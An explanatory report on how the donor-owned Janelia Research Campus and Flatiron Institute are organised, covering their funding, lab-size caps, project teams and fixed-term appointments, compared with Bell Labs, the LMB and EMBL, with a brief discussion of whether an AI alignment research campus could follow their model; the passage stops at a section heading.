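# Janelia and the Flatiron Institute: Donor-Run Research Campuses and Whether AI Alignment Could Copy Them

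## What are Janelia and the Flatiron Institute?

The Janelia Research Campus in Ashburn, Virginia, and the Flatiron Institute in New York City are research institutes, each owned and funded by a philanthropy. Janelia belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), and its scientists work on biology, mostly on the brain and on the instruments for studying it. Flatiron belongs to the Simons Foundation, and its scientists use computation to study subjects ranging from proteins to galaxies.

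A donor can fund science by giving grants to university scientists, who keep working in the university's buildings and under its rules, or by hiring scientists, putting them in one place and paying for their research directly. Most philanthropies only give grants. HHMI and the Simons Foundation support university scientists too, but each has also built an in-house campus, a research site owned by the donor institution, which employs the scientists there and funds their research.

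### HHMI's decision in 2001

HHMI dates from 1953 and describes itself as both a biomedical research organisation and a philanthropy. It pays for its work with the returns on its endowment, a large pool of invested money. Its total assets were about $29.5 billion at the end of its 2025 fiscal year, according to Impala's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, an online profile of the charity's finances.

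The largest part of HHMI's spending goes to its Investigators, who run laboratories at universities and research institutes across the United States. An Investigator stays at the university but becomes an HHMI employee for a seven-year term, which HHMI can renew indefinitely after successful reviews. In 2001 HHMI had 300 Investigators, and its leaders were discussing whether to add 60 more. They chose to build a campus instead. Gerald Rubin and Erin O'Shea recounted the decision in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* in 2019, when Rubin was Janelia's director and O'Shea was HHMI's president.

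HHMI already employed its Investigators, so the choice was mainly about where scientists would work and who would set the conditions, rather than whether to employ people or give grants. Sixty more Investigators would have meant sixty more university labs, each in its own department. A campus built for the same purpose would put scientists from different disciplines in one building, under rules that HHMI could write from scratch.

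The Simons Foundation faced a simpler choice between making grants and running its own institute. It had funded outside scientists since the 1990s and added an institute in 2016. Both donors kept their older method. In 2019, by Rubin and O'Shea's figures, Janelia took just under 15% of HHMI's annual operating budget, and the Investigators were still the largest item.

According to Janelia's own history, the idea for the campus came from a conversation in 1999 between Rubin, a geneticist who was then an HHMI Investigator, and Thomas Cech, a Nobel laureate about to become HHMI's president. They and their colleagues were dissatisfied with the ordinary university laboratory. They thought that some of the deepest questions in biology needed people from several disciplines working together, that too few scientists were building new research tools, and that experienced scientists had too few places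 where they could keep doing experiments themselves instead of managing others who did them.

### How a university lab works

A professor heads the lab. Funding agencies call the professor the principal investigator, or PI, meaning the scientist who leads a project and is responsible for the money. The university usually provides a salary, rooms and, for a new professor, a starting fund to buy equipment and hire the first few people. After that, the PI must find most of the research money elsewhere. In American biomedicine, the main source is the National Institutes of Health, a government agency. The PI writes a proposal, a panel of other scientists scores it against competing ones, and most proposals fail. A successful proposal typically funds a few years of work, and the PI starts writing the next one well before the money runs out.

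Most people in the lab are in training. PhD students stay for perhaps five or six years and leave with a degree. Postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, have finished a PhD and take a temporary job in somebody else's lab, usually for a few years, hoping to get their own lab afterward. Many will not get one, because universities train far more scientists than they have professorships for. A lab may also have a technician or a staff scientist, but a PI who depends on short grants has trouble promising anybody a long career. A professional engineer who wants to spend ten years perfecting one microscope does not fit easily into this arrangement.

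Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university can end only for serious cause or in exceptional circumstances. A new assistant professor in the United States commonly has about six years to earn it. The people who decide consider the candidate's published papers, grants and reputation among other scientists in the field. Biologists use the order of names on a paper to judge who deserves the credit, so a young professor has a stronger reason to lead their own project than to spend two years helping with someone else's.

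Rubin and O'Shea argued that new professors quickly give up hands-on research because writing grants, teaching and running the lab fill their time. They also argued that universities rarely assemble teams to turn a promising prototype into something other labs can use, which they blamed on career structures and funding rules. Both had an obvious interest in the contrast, but their description will be familiar to anyone who has watched a new professor in the year before a grant deadline. They had less reason to discuss the university system's strengths. Students provide a steady supply of new people, and tenure protects scientists whose subjects have gone out of fashion. A PI with grants from two or three agencies can also survive losing the support of one, which a scientist with a single employer and a single funder cannot.

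An HHMI Investigator gets long-term, flexible funding but still belongs to a university department and staffs the lab largely with students and postdocs. Janelia's founders wanted to change those arrangements too.

### Janelia

Rubin took over the planning in 2002, and builders broke ground in 2003, before anyone had settled what biological questions the scientists would work on. HHMI had already decided that groups would be small, that it would provide all their research money, and that group leaders would still do experiments. The research subjects came out of a series of workshops in 2004: how circuits of nerve cells process information, and imaging, meaning new microscopes and the software to analyse what they record.

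The campus opened in October 2006 as Janelia Farm. It cost $500 million, according to Weir's *Janelia Farm staffing up*, published in *The Scientist* that month. It stands on 281 acres beside the Potomac River, about 55 kilometres upstream from Washington, DC, and also has a 408-acre island. In 2019, more than a quarter of the people who worked there lived on site in apartments and townhouses.

Janelia is made up of small independent labs, project teams, and shared resources. Each lab is headed by a group leader. Project teams, which consist almost entirely of staff scientists, take a tool or dataset that a small lab has shown to be possible and develop it until many labs can use it. Shared resources are central facilities for work such as instrument design and electron microscopy, with expert staff who can help any group. HHMI still advertises the same terms to recruits as it did at the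 start: stable internal funding, shared resources, and no grant writing or teaching.

Janelia's size depends on who is counted. Rubin and O'Shea reported in 2019 that it had more than 350 scientists, 190 of them in its 41 labs. Janelia's *Our Research* listed 48 labs and five large project teams in mid-2026. An undated Janelia flyer gives a total of about 600 employees, which presumably includes building, housing and administrative staff. HHMI first planned a smaller campus, with a permanent research staff of about 250 by 2010.

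Nelson Spruston, a neuroscientist who came to the campus in 2011, has been its third executive director since August 2024. Rubin is still there as head of biology, and O'Shea is still president of HHMI.

At the start of 2026 Janelia had two research areas that were each supposed to run for 15 years: Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, begun in 2019, on how the brain makes thought possible, and 4D Cellular Physiology, begun in 2022, on how cells work together in living tissue. It also had two areas with no end date, one for molecular tools and imaging and one for computation and theory. In June 2026 HHMI decided to close both 15-year areas early and phase out research on rodents, according to *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026), an article on the neuroscience news site *The Transmitter*. Six to eight rodent labs have roughly three years to wind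 down.

In their place, Janelia is focusing on *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult, so a microscope can in principle record activity across its whole brain. A second project will build an AI system to help scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the data. According to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?*, Janelia's leaders expect the number of scientists working on the fish to rise from about 10 to 100 or more. That is a large commitment to one animal for a campus with 48 labs.

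### The Flatiron Institute

Jim Simons, a mathematician who made a fortune in finance, and his wife Marilyn founded the Simons Foundation in 1994 to support mathematics and basic science. He died in 2024, and she chairs the board. The Simons Foundation's *Annual Report 2025 Edition* (2026) lists unaudited total assets of $4.66 billion at the end of 2025, about a sixth of what HHMI has. The foundation still makes grants in mathematics and physical sciences, life sciences, autism and neuroscience, and public engagement with science.

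The Flatiron Institute opened in 2016 as an internal division of the Simons Foundation. According to the foundation's *About* page, the institute's mission is to advance research through computational methods: data analysis, theory, modelling and simulation. Its scientists write programs, run them on large computers and work out the mathematics, often using data that other people have collected. Because they do not keep animals or build microscopes, Flatiron is much simpler to house than Janelia, and it occupies offices in Manhattan rather than a riverside estate like Janelia's.

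Five centers do most of Flatiron's research, one each for computational astrophysics, biology, mathematics, neuroscience and quantum physics. A sixth unit, the Scientific Computing Core, runs the computers, from desktop PCs to supercomputers, and serves only Flatiron's researchers. The Simons Foundation has also started smaller initiatives inside the institute, including one on designing better catalysts by computer and one on AI models that learn from scientific measurements and simulations rather than text.

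The foundation has more than 500 employees, about half of them scientists, but that figure includes the grant-making side. The Flatiron Institute's mathematics center has around 50 members, according to its recruitment notice for 2026, *Research Scientist/Research Scientist*. If the other four centers are about as large, Flatiron has about 250 researchers, which fits the foundation's total reasonably well. This estimate could be off by a good margin.

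David Spergel, an astrophysicist, has been president of the Simons Foundation since 2021. Its *Leadership* page lists a chief science officer, Gregory Gabadadze, and heads for each grant programme, but no director for Flatiron as a whole. Janelia, by contrast, has always had one person in charge on site.

| | Janelia Research Campus | Flatiron Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | HHMI | Simons Foundation |
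| Year opened | 2006 | 2016 |
| Fields | Neuroscience, imaging and other research tools, computation and theory; from 2026, whole-brain imaging in a transparent fish | Computational astrophysics, biology, mathematics, neuroscience and quantum physics |
| Headcount | About 600 employees; 48 labs | Perhaps 250 researchers (estimate) |
| Who may lead a group | Group leaders, from early-career scientists to senior ones, on limited terms without tenure | Scientists on the foundation's staff, within a center |
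| Outside grants | Not allowed for group leaders | Not needed, since the foundation pays for the research |

### Alignment research and the idea of a campus

Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes training methods, tests for deception or other unwanted behaviour, and attempts to understand what happens inside a model. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do a great deal of it, as do independent nonprofits, university groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Each setting has a drawback familiar from Janelia's history. Companies have the most capable models and the most computing power, but they also sell the systems under study and control what their employees may publish. Nonprofits have no product to protect, but many are small, depend on one grant after another and have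 to find their own engineers. University researchers face the same pressure for papers and grants as biologists do, usually with far less computing power than a company has. Government institutes answer to ministers, whose priorities can change. These drawbacks raise the question of whether donors should build an alignment campus, where in-house scientists would have steady money and shared engineers. An obvious difficulty is access, because HHMI could buy or build nearly everything its biologists needed, whereas the most capable AI models belong to companies that decide who may examine them and how closely. Another is time, because HHMI took five years to get from its decision to an open building, which is a very long time in AI.

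## What did Janelia's planners take from Bell Labs and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology?

Gerald Rubin knew one of Janelia's models firsthand. In the early 1970s he did his PhD at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, England, which belongs to the Medical Research Council (MRC), a British government funder. In *Building genetic tools in Drosophila research* (2016), an interview with Ross Cagan, he recalled Nobel laureates there who did experiments eight hours a day, five days a week. He called it "a rude awakening" to return to American labs, where nobody of that rank did so.

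When Rubin took over the planning in 2002, he and his HHMI colleagues compared the LMB with Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. According to Janelia's own history, they found that both labs, in their most productive periods, had small research groups, group leaders who did experiments themselves, internal funding, excellent shared facilities, limited tenure, and a high regard for originality and collegiality. When HHMI advertised for Janelia's first group leaders, it added that both labs had judged their own scientists instead of relying on outside experts.

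Rubin joked in Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* that he could name where he had stolen each of the ideas behind Janelia. In *Janelia Farm*, published in *Cell* in 2006, he called the campus an experiment in "the social engineering of research communities" and complained that American research had become too conservative.

### Bell Labs

AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925. Its staff grew from about 15,000 in the late 1960s to 25,000 in the early 1980s, when the labs spent $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in today's money (Gertner, 2026, *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*). Its scientists and engineers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and have won 11 Nobel Prizes.

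Most of these people were not doing basic research. Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of innovation, estimated in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* that basic researchers made up between 7% and 18% of the staff, depending on the year and who was counting. In the late 1960s that would have been about 1,000 to 2,700 people. Janelia's planners were mainly interested in these basic researchers.

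AT&T could afford Bell Labs because it had a regulated monopoly on American telephone service. A few pennies of every dollar customers paid for long-distance calls went to research and development, according to *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010). Researchers could choose their own approach, but their subject had to have some relevance to communications. When the physicist John Bardeen arrived in early 1946, his colleague William Shockley asked him to find out why the group's attempts to build a semiconductor amplifier had failed. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface were blocking the electric field. He and Walter Brattain then spent more than a year studying those electrons as a problem in basic physics, and their work led to the first transistor in late 1947.

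Gilliam described the arrangement as a "long leash, but a narrow fence". A basic researcher's boss acted more like an adviser, but researchers could not refuse a request for help from the engineers. About a tenth of the staff were systems engineers, who studied the telephone network in detail and looked for places where new research might improve it. John Pierce, who spent 35 years at Bell Labs, arrived in 1936 with almost no instructions beyond "vacuum tubes" and found this very confusing. He worked out what to do by talking to people who needed better tubes. After he left, he called too much freedom "horrible". Managers typically had strong technical records of their own, according to a review of Gertner's book in Physics World.

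### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

The LMB was far smaller than Bell Labs. It had no more than 250 scientists and support staff, in at most 30,000 square feet of laboratory space, according to HHMI's planning notes, published by Janelia as *Models of Inspiration*. Its scientists won Nobel Prizes on eight occasions for discoveries made between 1950 and 1980, including the structure of DNA, methods for reading DNA sequences, and a way to make identical antibodies in large quantities.

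In *Building for the future*, Pelham (2013), then the LMB's director, thought the most important difference between the LMB and a university department was that the MRC provided over 80% of the lab's money, in five-year blocks. Groups had no rigid budgets, so the lab could move money when an experiment needed it. They also shared most of the equipment. The MRC reviewed the lab as a whole, which gave each scientist a reason to want the others to do well.

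The lab also handled promotion internally. When Greg Winter came up for tenure in the mid-1980s, his division head, Fred Sanger, suggested that he apply his protein engineering methods to antibodies instead of enzymes. Winter did, and the work led to antibody drugs. Luka Gebel and two Cambridge colleagues later studied the lab's archive and interviewed its managers. According to King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024), they found that the lab reviewed projects every five years and could stop them, set no strict publication targets for tenure, and preferred to develop its own junior scientists. It also gave teams credit when other groups in the building adopted their tools.

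So the LMB did grant tenure. Rubin told Harvard Magazine that both of his models had high turnover and that tenure is incompatible with turnover, which is hard to reconcile with Pelham's account of projects lasting more than 20 years. Venki Ramakrishnan, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ribosome, moved to the LMB from the United States partly for the security. Bell Labs fits Rubin's description somewhat better. Pierce stayed for most of his working life, but Bardeen, Shockley and other well-known physicists eventually left for universities.

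### Fixed terms from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), headquartered in Heidelberg, Germany, offered a clearer precedent for limited appointments. Its group leaders got five years, almost always followed by four more, and then had to leave. About 15% had open-ended appointments in return for administrative duties, and the director could end those appointments with four years' notice.

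HHMI's planners noted a belief that this worked because group leaders have less to compete over, and cooperate more, when nearly everyone has to leave after the same period, however good they are. The planners gave no data for this, though it sounds plausible.

Janelia copied EMBL's limited term but at first did not set the same limit for everyone. Under the plan described in Physics Today's *New Hughes Center a Biological Reflection of the Old Bell Labs* (2004), a group leader would get six years, and then HHMI would either offer five more years or help them move out over two years. "We want people to want to leave," Rubin said. He expected them to stay for perhaps 10 or 15 years. But if managers decide case by case who stays, colleagues still compete for renewal, and Janelia may not get the benefit that people saw at EMBL.

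Janelia's cap on group size also had a precedent. The Carnegie Institution's embryology department in Baltimore, where Rubin worked in the early 1980s, limited every group leader, including the director, to eight additional researchers. Janelia set a lower limit of six people per group. Rubin reasoned that a person can have meaningful dealings with only about 20 others, so members of a 20-person lab will never get around to talking to the lab next door.

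| | Bell Labs | LMB | EMBL | Janelia as planned in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | AT&T's telephone income | The MRC | European governments | HHMI's endowment |
| Group size | Small | Small | About 10 on average | At most 6 |
| Outside grants | No | A minor share by 2013 | Yes | No |
| How long leaders could stay | A whole career | A whole career, with tenure | Nine years for most | Six years, then perhaps five more |

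### What Janelia could not copy

HHMI reproduced the steady funding of Bell Labs and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology better than their other features. When Janelia opened, its budget was $80 million a year, about half a percent of HHMI's $16 billion endowment. Relying on that endowment is arguably safer than relying on a telephone monopoly, which a court can break up, or on a government grant, although HHMI's leaders can still change their minds, as they did in June 2026.

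Students were harder. The LMB could draw on Cambridge's, Rubin among them, while Janelia could bring in only a few through agreements with universities.

Janelia also had no telephone network to supply it with problems, so HHMI had to look for them. At the workshops in 2004, Rubin asked more than 200 researchers to name a really important problem and argue convincingly that 100 people, supported for 10 years, would have at least a 20% chance of solving it. He called this the "thousand-person-year problem". He also proposed what became known as the deletion test, after the geneticist's habit of removing a gene to learn what it does. Under this test, a question might belong at Janelia if nobody else would answer it in about the same time without Janelia.

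These are sensible ways to choose a subject, but they don't ensure that anyone needs the results. Pierce thought Bell Labs succeeded because others in the company needed its work and were anxious to get it. A research institute without ties to teaching, manufacturing or an operating business seemed to him "a terribly sterile idea", and Janelia had none of those ties. The founders partly addressed this by putting the people who build microscopes and other tools beside the biologists who need them. This gives the toolmakers demanding users nearby, but it does less for the biologists, whose results go mainly to other biologists.

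### Learning only from successes

The planners chose labs that were already famous. Suppose 40 labs once had small groups and a single generous sponsor, and two of them became great. A team that visited only those two would list the same features as if all 40 had become great. The team could learn from the list that a lab with these features can succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed.

HHMI's own notes describe three institutions that the planners admired but that did not fully fit the list. The Carnegie department got half its money from outside sources. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York got about 80% from outside and had groups of up to 20. EMBL let its group leaders apply for outside grants. Internal funding and very small groups therefore cannot be necessary for success, though they may still help.

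Failures are harder to find, but Riordan pointed out that companies founded many central research labs in the 1950s and 1960s in imitation of Bell Labs, and that these also declined. He blamed the loss of protected income and the difficulty of turning a separate lab's results into products. When Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left another chip company to start Intel in 1968, they deliberately did without a separate research lab. The corporate labs that imitated Bell Labs are the closest thing to the comparison group that HHMI's planners lacked, but a fair test would require checking which of Rubin's features each one had.

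The LMB also started with extraordinary people. When it moved into its own building in early 1962, Sanger already had a Nobel Prize. By the end of the year Francis Crick, Max Perutz and John Kendrew had won theirs, for work they had done before the move. Almost any set of rules would have looked good with that staff. Pelham thought the lab's culture was much easier to maintain than to create, which is discouraging for a new campus like Janelia.

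### Why did Bell Labs work?

People who have studied Bell Labs still disagree about why it succeeded. Riordan emphasised the monopoly's money combined with a clear mission. Gertner gave some credit to luck and to Mervin Kelly, the manager who hired many of its best scientists during the Depression, when few others could afford to. But he thought the main reason was probably its link to a company that could manufacture inventions and use them across a national network. Gilliam also stressed contact with practical problems, and he thought modern admirers greatly exaggerate how free the researchers were.

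*Why Bell Labs worked*, an essay from the venture capital firm 1517, takes the opposite view. It credits radical freedom and Kelly's taste in people, and notes that Google, Microsoft and Apple have all earned more than AT&T did when it started the lab, yet none has a comparable lab. The firm was also advertising its own programme of $100,000 investments in promising people, so it had a reason to prefer this explanation. A former Bell Labs postdoc replied in the comments that the essay had left out steady funding protected from shareholders, which even a very rich company may lack.

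Bell Labs needed both money and managers who wanted to spend it on long-term science. In the 1920s AT&T already had its telephone income, but the lab's commitment to basic research was "hit-or-miss", according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, managers who still believed in basic research found it increasingly hard to justify. The historian Orville Butler, replying to Riordan in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (2010), added that the monopoly had a drawback. AT&T often delayed using what Bell Labs invented, and its products lasted about 20 years on average in the 1950s. Competition later cut that to around six months, but the inventions became more incremental.

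If Gilliam is even partly right, Janelia copied the more visible part of Bell Labs, its small groups of free scientists, without the systems engineers and the telephone company that steered those scientists toward useful problems.

### New laboratories that claim the example

Founders still invoke Bell Labs. *Bell Labs 2.0?* (Rogers, 2026), published in *Science* in January 2026, describes Episteme, a venture with billionaire backers that aims to free researchers from bureaucracy. Rogers thought history made this "a tall task". The US government is also trying new ways to fund research. This year the National Science Foundation, which mostly supports university scientists, launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative to back large scientific bets. *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) calls it the first federal programme of its kind. Neal Lane, a former director of the foundation,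 has criticised it (*National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'*, Physics World, 2026).

An older proposal probably deals best with the problem of learning only from successes. Tsao (2025), in *Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future*, suggested about ten labs, each inside a company that would supply practical problems and $20 million a year. Government agencies or philanthropies would add $100 million a year to each. After perhaps ten years, the funders would compare the labs' contributions to public science and renew only the best seven or eight. The funders would then know something about labs that did badly, unlike HHMI's planners when they drew up their list.

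## How do small groups, internal funding and limited terms work at Janelia?

Janelia's founders listed features they admired in other labs. To build a working campus from that list, they had to decide how many people a scientist may hire, who pays, and when the scientist has to leave. HHMI has revised these decisions since 2006, mostly by starting new labs smaller and setting firmer limits on how long their leaders can stay.

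### The group-size cap

Janelia opened with ten group leaders and six fellows, who were independent scientists with smaller labs. HHMI let each group leader have two to six lab members and each fellow up to two. The leader did not count toward the limit, so a lab could have at most seven people.

The cap was meant to keep leaders doing experiments. David Stern, an evolutionary biologist who moved to Janelia from Princeton in 2011, had found that hard at a university. He had tenure and was well funded as an HHMI Investigator, but he also had a lab of 12 people, teaching and administrative work. He told HHMI that he could manage only 30 minutes of lab work in the morning and 30 in the evening. HHMI used his story to advertise for more recruits, but it still suggests that generous funding alone does not give a professor time for experiments. Hubel (2009), a neurobiologist and Nobel laureate,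 thought the problem was general, though this was his opinion and not the result of a survey. He described university biomedical groups of 5 to 20 trainees whose leaders had little or no time for experiments, and recommended smaller groups.

Besides capping lab size, Janelia required its scientists to spend 75% of their time at the bench, according to *Lack of tenure creates a dynamic lab environment* (2011), an article for Nature's careers pages. Most labs stayed below the maximum size. In 2019 the average lab had between four and five people.

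That year HHMI announced that scientists in their first independent job would start with smaller groups. They would get money for two lab members, and for more after passing a first review. Rubin and O'Shea believed that a group of two at Janelia was equivalent to a group of five at a university, because the leader could concentrate on research and use the shared resources. They gave no measurements to support this. If neither number includes the leader, Janelia has to make up the work of three people. A leader freed from teaching and grant writing might do the work of one, which leaves about two for shared staff. That seems possible for a lab that needs a new microscope or thousands of lines of software, and less likely for one that mainly needs people to train mice.

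Very small labs are also fragile. Douglas Koshland, a geneticist who spent years at the Carnegie Institution, which capped labs at eight people, pointed out in *Lack of tenure creates a dynamic lab environment* that when two people leave a lab of four, only two remain. He still favoured small labs because their leaders can do research themselves.

### Internal funding

Group leaders do not need outside grants, and HHMI bars Janelia researchers from taking them from governments, companies or other charities under its policy *Grants, Fellowships, and Awards*, last updated in January 2025. Researchers also may not be listed as unpaid consultants on another institution's application to a government agency, but a lab head can write a letter promising to collaborate without pay if the application succeeds.

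The policy has a few exceptions. In unusual circumstances, Janelia itself can apply to another charity for at least $1 million, provided the money is for a large project team or a shared facility. Postdocs may compete for certain outside fellowships, but HHMI, rather than the fellowship, pays the winners while they remain at Janelia. Scientists can accept prizes they did not apply for, as long as the conditions do not restrict their research.

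In return, HHMI pays for everything. Soon after the campus opened, Rubin told Harvard Magazine that a group leader would get a million dollars a year for research instead of a salary for life. According to *Research Head/Senior Group Leader*, a later job notice posted by FEMS, a federation of microbiology societies, HHMI planned to spend about $250 million over 15 years on one research area with up to 13 to 15 group leaders. That works out at $1.1 million to $1.3 million per lab per year, if the budget covered only the labs. A new lab with two members presumably gets less than the average.

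Moving to Janelia can save a scientist a lot of time. Tamir Gonen, a structural biologist who joined in the same year as Stern, had needed many grants to maintain his microscopes at the University of Washington. He told HHMI that he wrote about 12 reports a year there, some of them 12 pages long, on grants he had already won. He also taught a biochemistry course with 650 students.

Rubin's second argument was about the choice of research. He told HHMI that grant panels tend to be very conservative, and that having to describe the work in advance makes it hard to follow up an unexpected result. At Janelia a group leader can drop a plan without asking a funder for permission.

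Internal funding has disadvantages for the scientist as well as for HHMI. A grant panel may be slow and cautious, but it makes outsiders read a research plan closely, and winning a grant gives a scientist evidence of their quality that any university understands. Group leaders leave Janelia without that evidence. One group leader who has to leave because of the 2026 closures told McMurray that they worried about competing for university jobs without outside early-career funding or a long list of papers.

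### Shared resources

A lab of three cannot employ its own optical engineer, animal breeder and database programmer, so Janelia employs them centrally. Its shared services include instrument design, software development, electron microscopy, molecular biology and animal care. Janelia Experimental Technology, a group of engineers, designs and builds instruments that nobody sells. A biologist explains what an experiment requires, and the engineers work with the lab from the first idea to the finished device.

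According to Janelia, research groups pay for most of the projects these engineers take on, but a central fund can sponsor work that would help several labs or is too risky for one lab to finance. Charging labs gives them a reason to request only what they need. It could also discourage a new group leader from trying an unproven instrument, which is presumably why the central fund exists.

Many universities also have shared facilities, but Janelia's groups depend on them more. A professor with 15 people can train a student to do a job passably when the central microscope is booked, but a group leader with two people is much less able to improvise.

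### Project teams

Shared staff can help a lab make a prototype, but turning it into a dependable tool takes more work. Suppose a lab engineers a protein that glows when a nerve cell is active, and shows that it works in a few cells. Other scientists will want a brighter version that responds faster and works in their animals. Someone has to make hundreds of variants, test them all the same way, and distribute the best. A lab of six has too few people for this, and a postdoc who needs first-author papers has little reason to spend three years on it.

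Rubin and O'Shea reported that Janelia often could not scale up such work adequately inside small labs, so it created project teams with different staff and management. The team that makes sensors for nerve-cell activity is mostly protein engineers and people who run automated tests, although most users of the sensors study brains.

The founders had expected small pilots to grow into the thousand-person-year projects they discussed in 2004. The project teams, which started in 2008, were much smaller. Janelia later had about 60 staff across five large projects, an average of 12 each, so a thousand person-years of work would take one team more than 80 years. The average understates the effort because, according to Janelia, lab heads on a project's steering committee often lend it postdocs and other staff. Even so, the founders seem to have overestimated how many people a project would need,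 or how many HHMI would pay for.

Project teams also have much less freedom than labs. According to Janelia's *Project Team Organization*, a project leader is responsible for finishing on time and on budget, and a steering committee of lab heads, project leaders, visitors and senior managers helps set the direction. An executive committee meets every quarter to discuss all the projects. Outside scientists review the large ones twice a year, and Janelia's advisory board must approve the funding before it goes to HHMI's trustees. A group leader, by contrast, may go five years between formal reviews. The difference makes sense, because managers can check whether a map of a fly's brain is on schedule, but they would mostly be guessing if they set a schedule for an idea nobody has had yet.

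Teams can also end. Janelia's *Project Teams* lists five past projects, along with the five large and six small ones now running. One past project, Fly Olympiad, developed automated tests of fly behaviour between 2009 and 2012 and used them on about 2,500 genetic lines. When it finished, its methods moved to a permanent technical group that supports other projects. This let Janelia close the project but keep the know-how, which a university often loses when a postdoc leaves.

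### Terms and reviews

According to HHMI's 2011 recruitment page *Scientists & Research*, Janelia's early group leaders came up for reappointment every five years after their first six years, with no stated limit on renewals. Fellows were appointed for five years.

The first reviews were due in 2012. Under the plan, each group leader would give a 45-minute presentation to about 20 scientists, half from the group that reviewed HHMI's Investigators and half from the group leader's own field. Rubin would add his view of the person as a colleague and mentor. Bringing in outsiders, which Bell Labs and the LMB had not done, probably made favouritism less likely, but it also gave each field's established scientists a say in whether an unconventional colleague should stay.

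In *Lack of tenure creates a dynamic lab environment*, Rubin said he expected about 80% of group leaders to pass. Those who failed would get up to $1 million a year for two years to help them move elsewhere. Those who passed but preferred to leave could get the same money and take HHMI Investigator status with them.

The 2019 rules, which Rubin and O'Shea set out, ended the open-ended renewals. Early-career group leaders get five years and, after a successful review, five more. Senior group leaders, who make up about a third of the total, get seven years, renewable once. At the end of the second early-career term, or of a senior term, group leaders can compete for a transfer ticket, which lets them continue as HHMI Investigators at another institution. Without a ticket, an early-career group leader receives two years of transitional funding, roughly $1.5 million in total, and a senior group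 leader receives about three times their annual budget.

The ten-year review is therefore unlike a tenure decision, because an early-career group leader who passes it still has to leave, though with a transfer ticket. This brings Janelia closer to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has equal terms for nearly everyone. But Janelia's group leaders still compete for the ticket, which is valuable. In 2006 HHMI was spending $470 million a year on slightly more than 300 Investigators, or about $1.5 million each. At that rate, the ticket's seven-year Investigator term would be worth more than $10 million, about seven times the transitional funding.

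| | 2006 to 2011 | 2019 rules | 2026 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab members at first | Up to two for a fellow, two to six for a group leader | Two for an early-career group leader | Two paid scientists |
| Lab members later | Up to six for a group leader | More after the first review | Four paid scientists in years five to ten |
| Early-career or ordinary term | Five years for a fellow; six for a group leader, then a review every five years | Five years, then five more | Up to ten years, with a review at five |
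| Senior term | No separate term | Seven years, renewable once | Not stated |
| Money for leavers | Up to $2 million over two years | About $1.5 million over two years, or three years' budget for a senior leader | Not stated |

The new early-career post looks a lot like the old fellowship, with a five-year term and two lab members, except that the holder can stay another five years and expand the lab.

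### A failed ten-year review

In a hypothetical case, Janelia hires a 29-year-old biologist straight from her PhD to develop sensors for nerve cells. She can hire two people, and chooses a postdoc and a technician. She doesn't apply for grants or teach courses, so she has time to do many of the experiments herself. When she needs an unusual microscope, Janelia's engineers build it and her lab pays for it. In her fourth year, a sensor works well enough for a project team to take over its development, and she joins the steering committee.

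She passes her review at five years, and her limit rises to four people. Five years later she competes for a transfer ticket and HHMI turns her down. She is 39 and has to leave, with roughly $750,000 a year for the next two years. She can bring that money to a university as her own starting fund, which should make it easier for her to find a job.

She then has to replace Janelia's funding. Janelia lets departing researchers apply for grants before they go, if the new institution submits the application and the grant begins after they leave. She may need to apply early, since most proposals fail and a second attempt takes many more months. Her late start with grants could also count against her, because the National Institutes of Health has normally treated applicants as early-stage, which gives them some advantage, for only ten years after their last degree. She would be submitting her first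 application near the end of that period, when professors her age might already be renewing their second grant.

How badly this goes depends on what she published. Karel Svoboda, a neurobiologist at Janelia who had also worked at Bell Labs, said in *Lack of tenure creates a dynamic lab environment* that a Janelia scientist could count as successful without a major paper. HHMI's reviewers may well agree, but the university department she applies to next doesn't have to.

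### The terms on offer in 2026

Janelia's recent recruitment notices mostly match the 2019 rules for early-career scientists. For jobs in computation and theory, with interviews in February 2026, Janelia offered terms of up to ten years, with a review at five. The offer included two paid scientists at first and four in the second half of the term. It offered the same terms to people who invent research tools. Janelia says candidates can apply before they finish a PhD, while a senior group leader needs at least ten years' experience running a lab, or the equivalent.

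Neither notice mentions the transfer ticket or transitional funding, although both would matter a lot to a candidate comparing Janelia with a university. HHMI did pay people to leave in 2026, and Rubin told McMurray that researchers with rodent labs would each get $1 million on top of their three years' notice. The advertised term is only a maximum, as group leaders found in June when HHMI closed their research areas early.

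### How the rules depend on one another

Janelia's rules depend on one another. The cap on group size gives leaders time for research but leaves them without enough specialists, so a foundation that copied only the cap would get small, struggling labs. Janelia's leaders also need shared staff. Shared staff can help with a prototype but cannot spend five years on one lab's invention, so Janelia needs project teams as well.

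Limited terms also work only if scientists can find jobs when they leave. Few good scientists would give up tenure for a job that ends after ten years if they expected to be unemployable afterward. Internal funding makes the next job harder to get, because it prevents them from building a record of grants. The transitional money partly compensates for this handicap, which Janelia itself imposes. It is therefore part of the system's basic cost, and a donor who treated it as optional would probably have trouble recruiting.

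The rules on group size and limited terms still conflict. Small groups have to collaborate to do anything large, but people who will soon look for another job need papers that a hiring committee will credit to them personally. Rubin and O'Shea acknowledged this tension. Janelia counts contributions to other people's work when it hires, reviews and allocates resources, and HHMI can reward a good collaborator with a transfer ticket. For people without a ticket, the next employer decides what a shared paper is worth, so someone in year eight may reasonably stop helping other labs.

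### Research on team size

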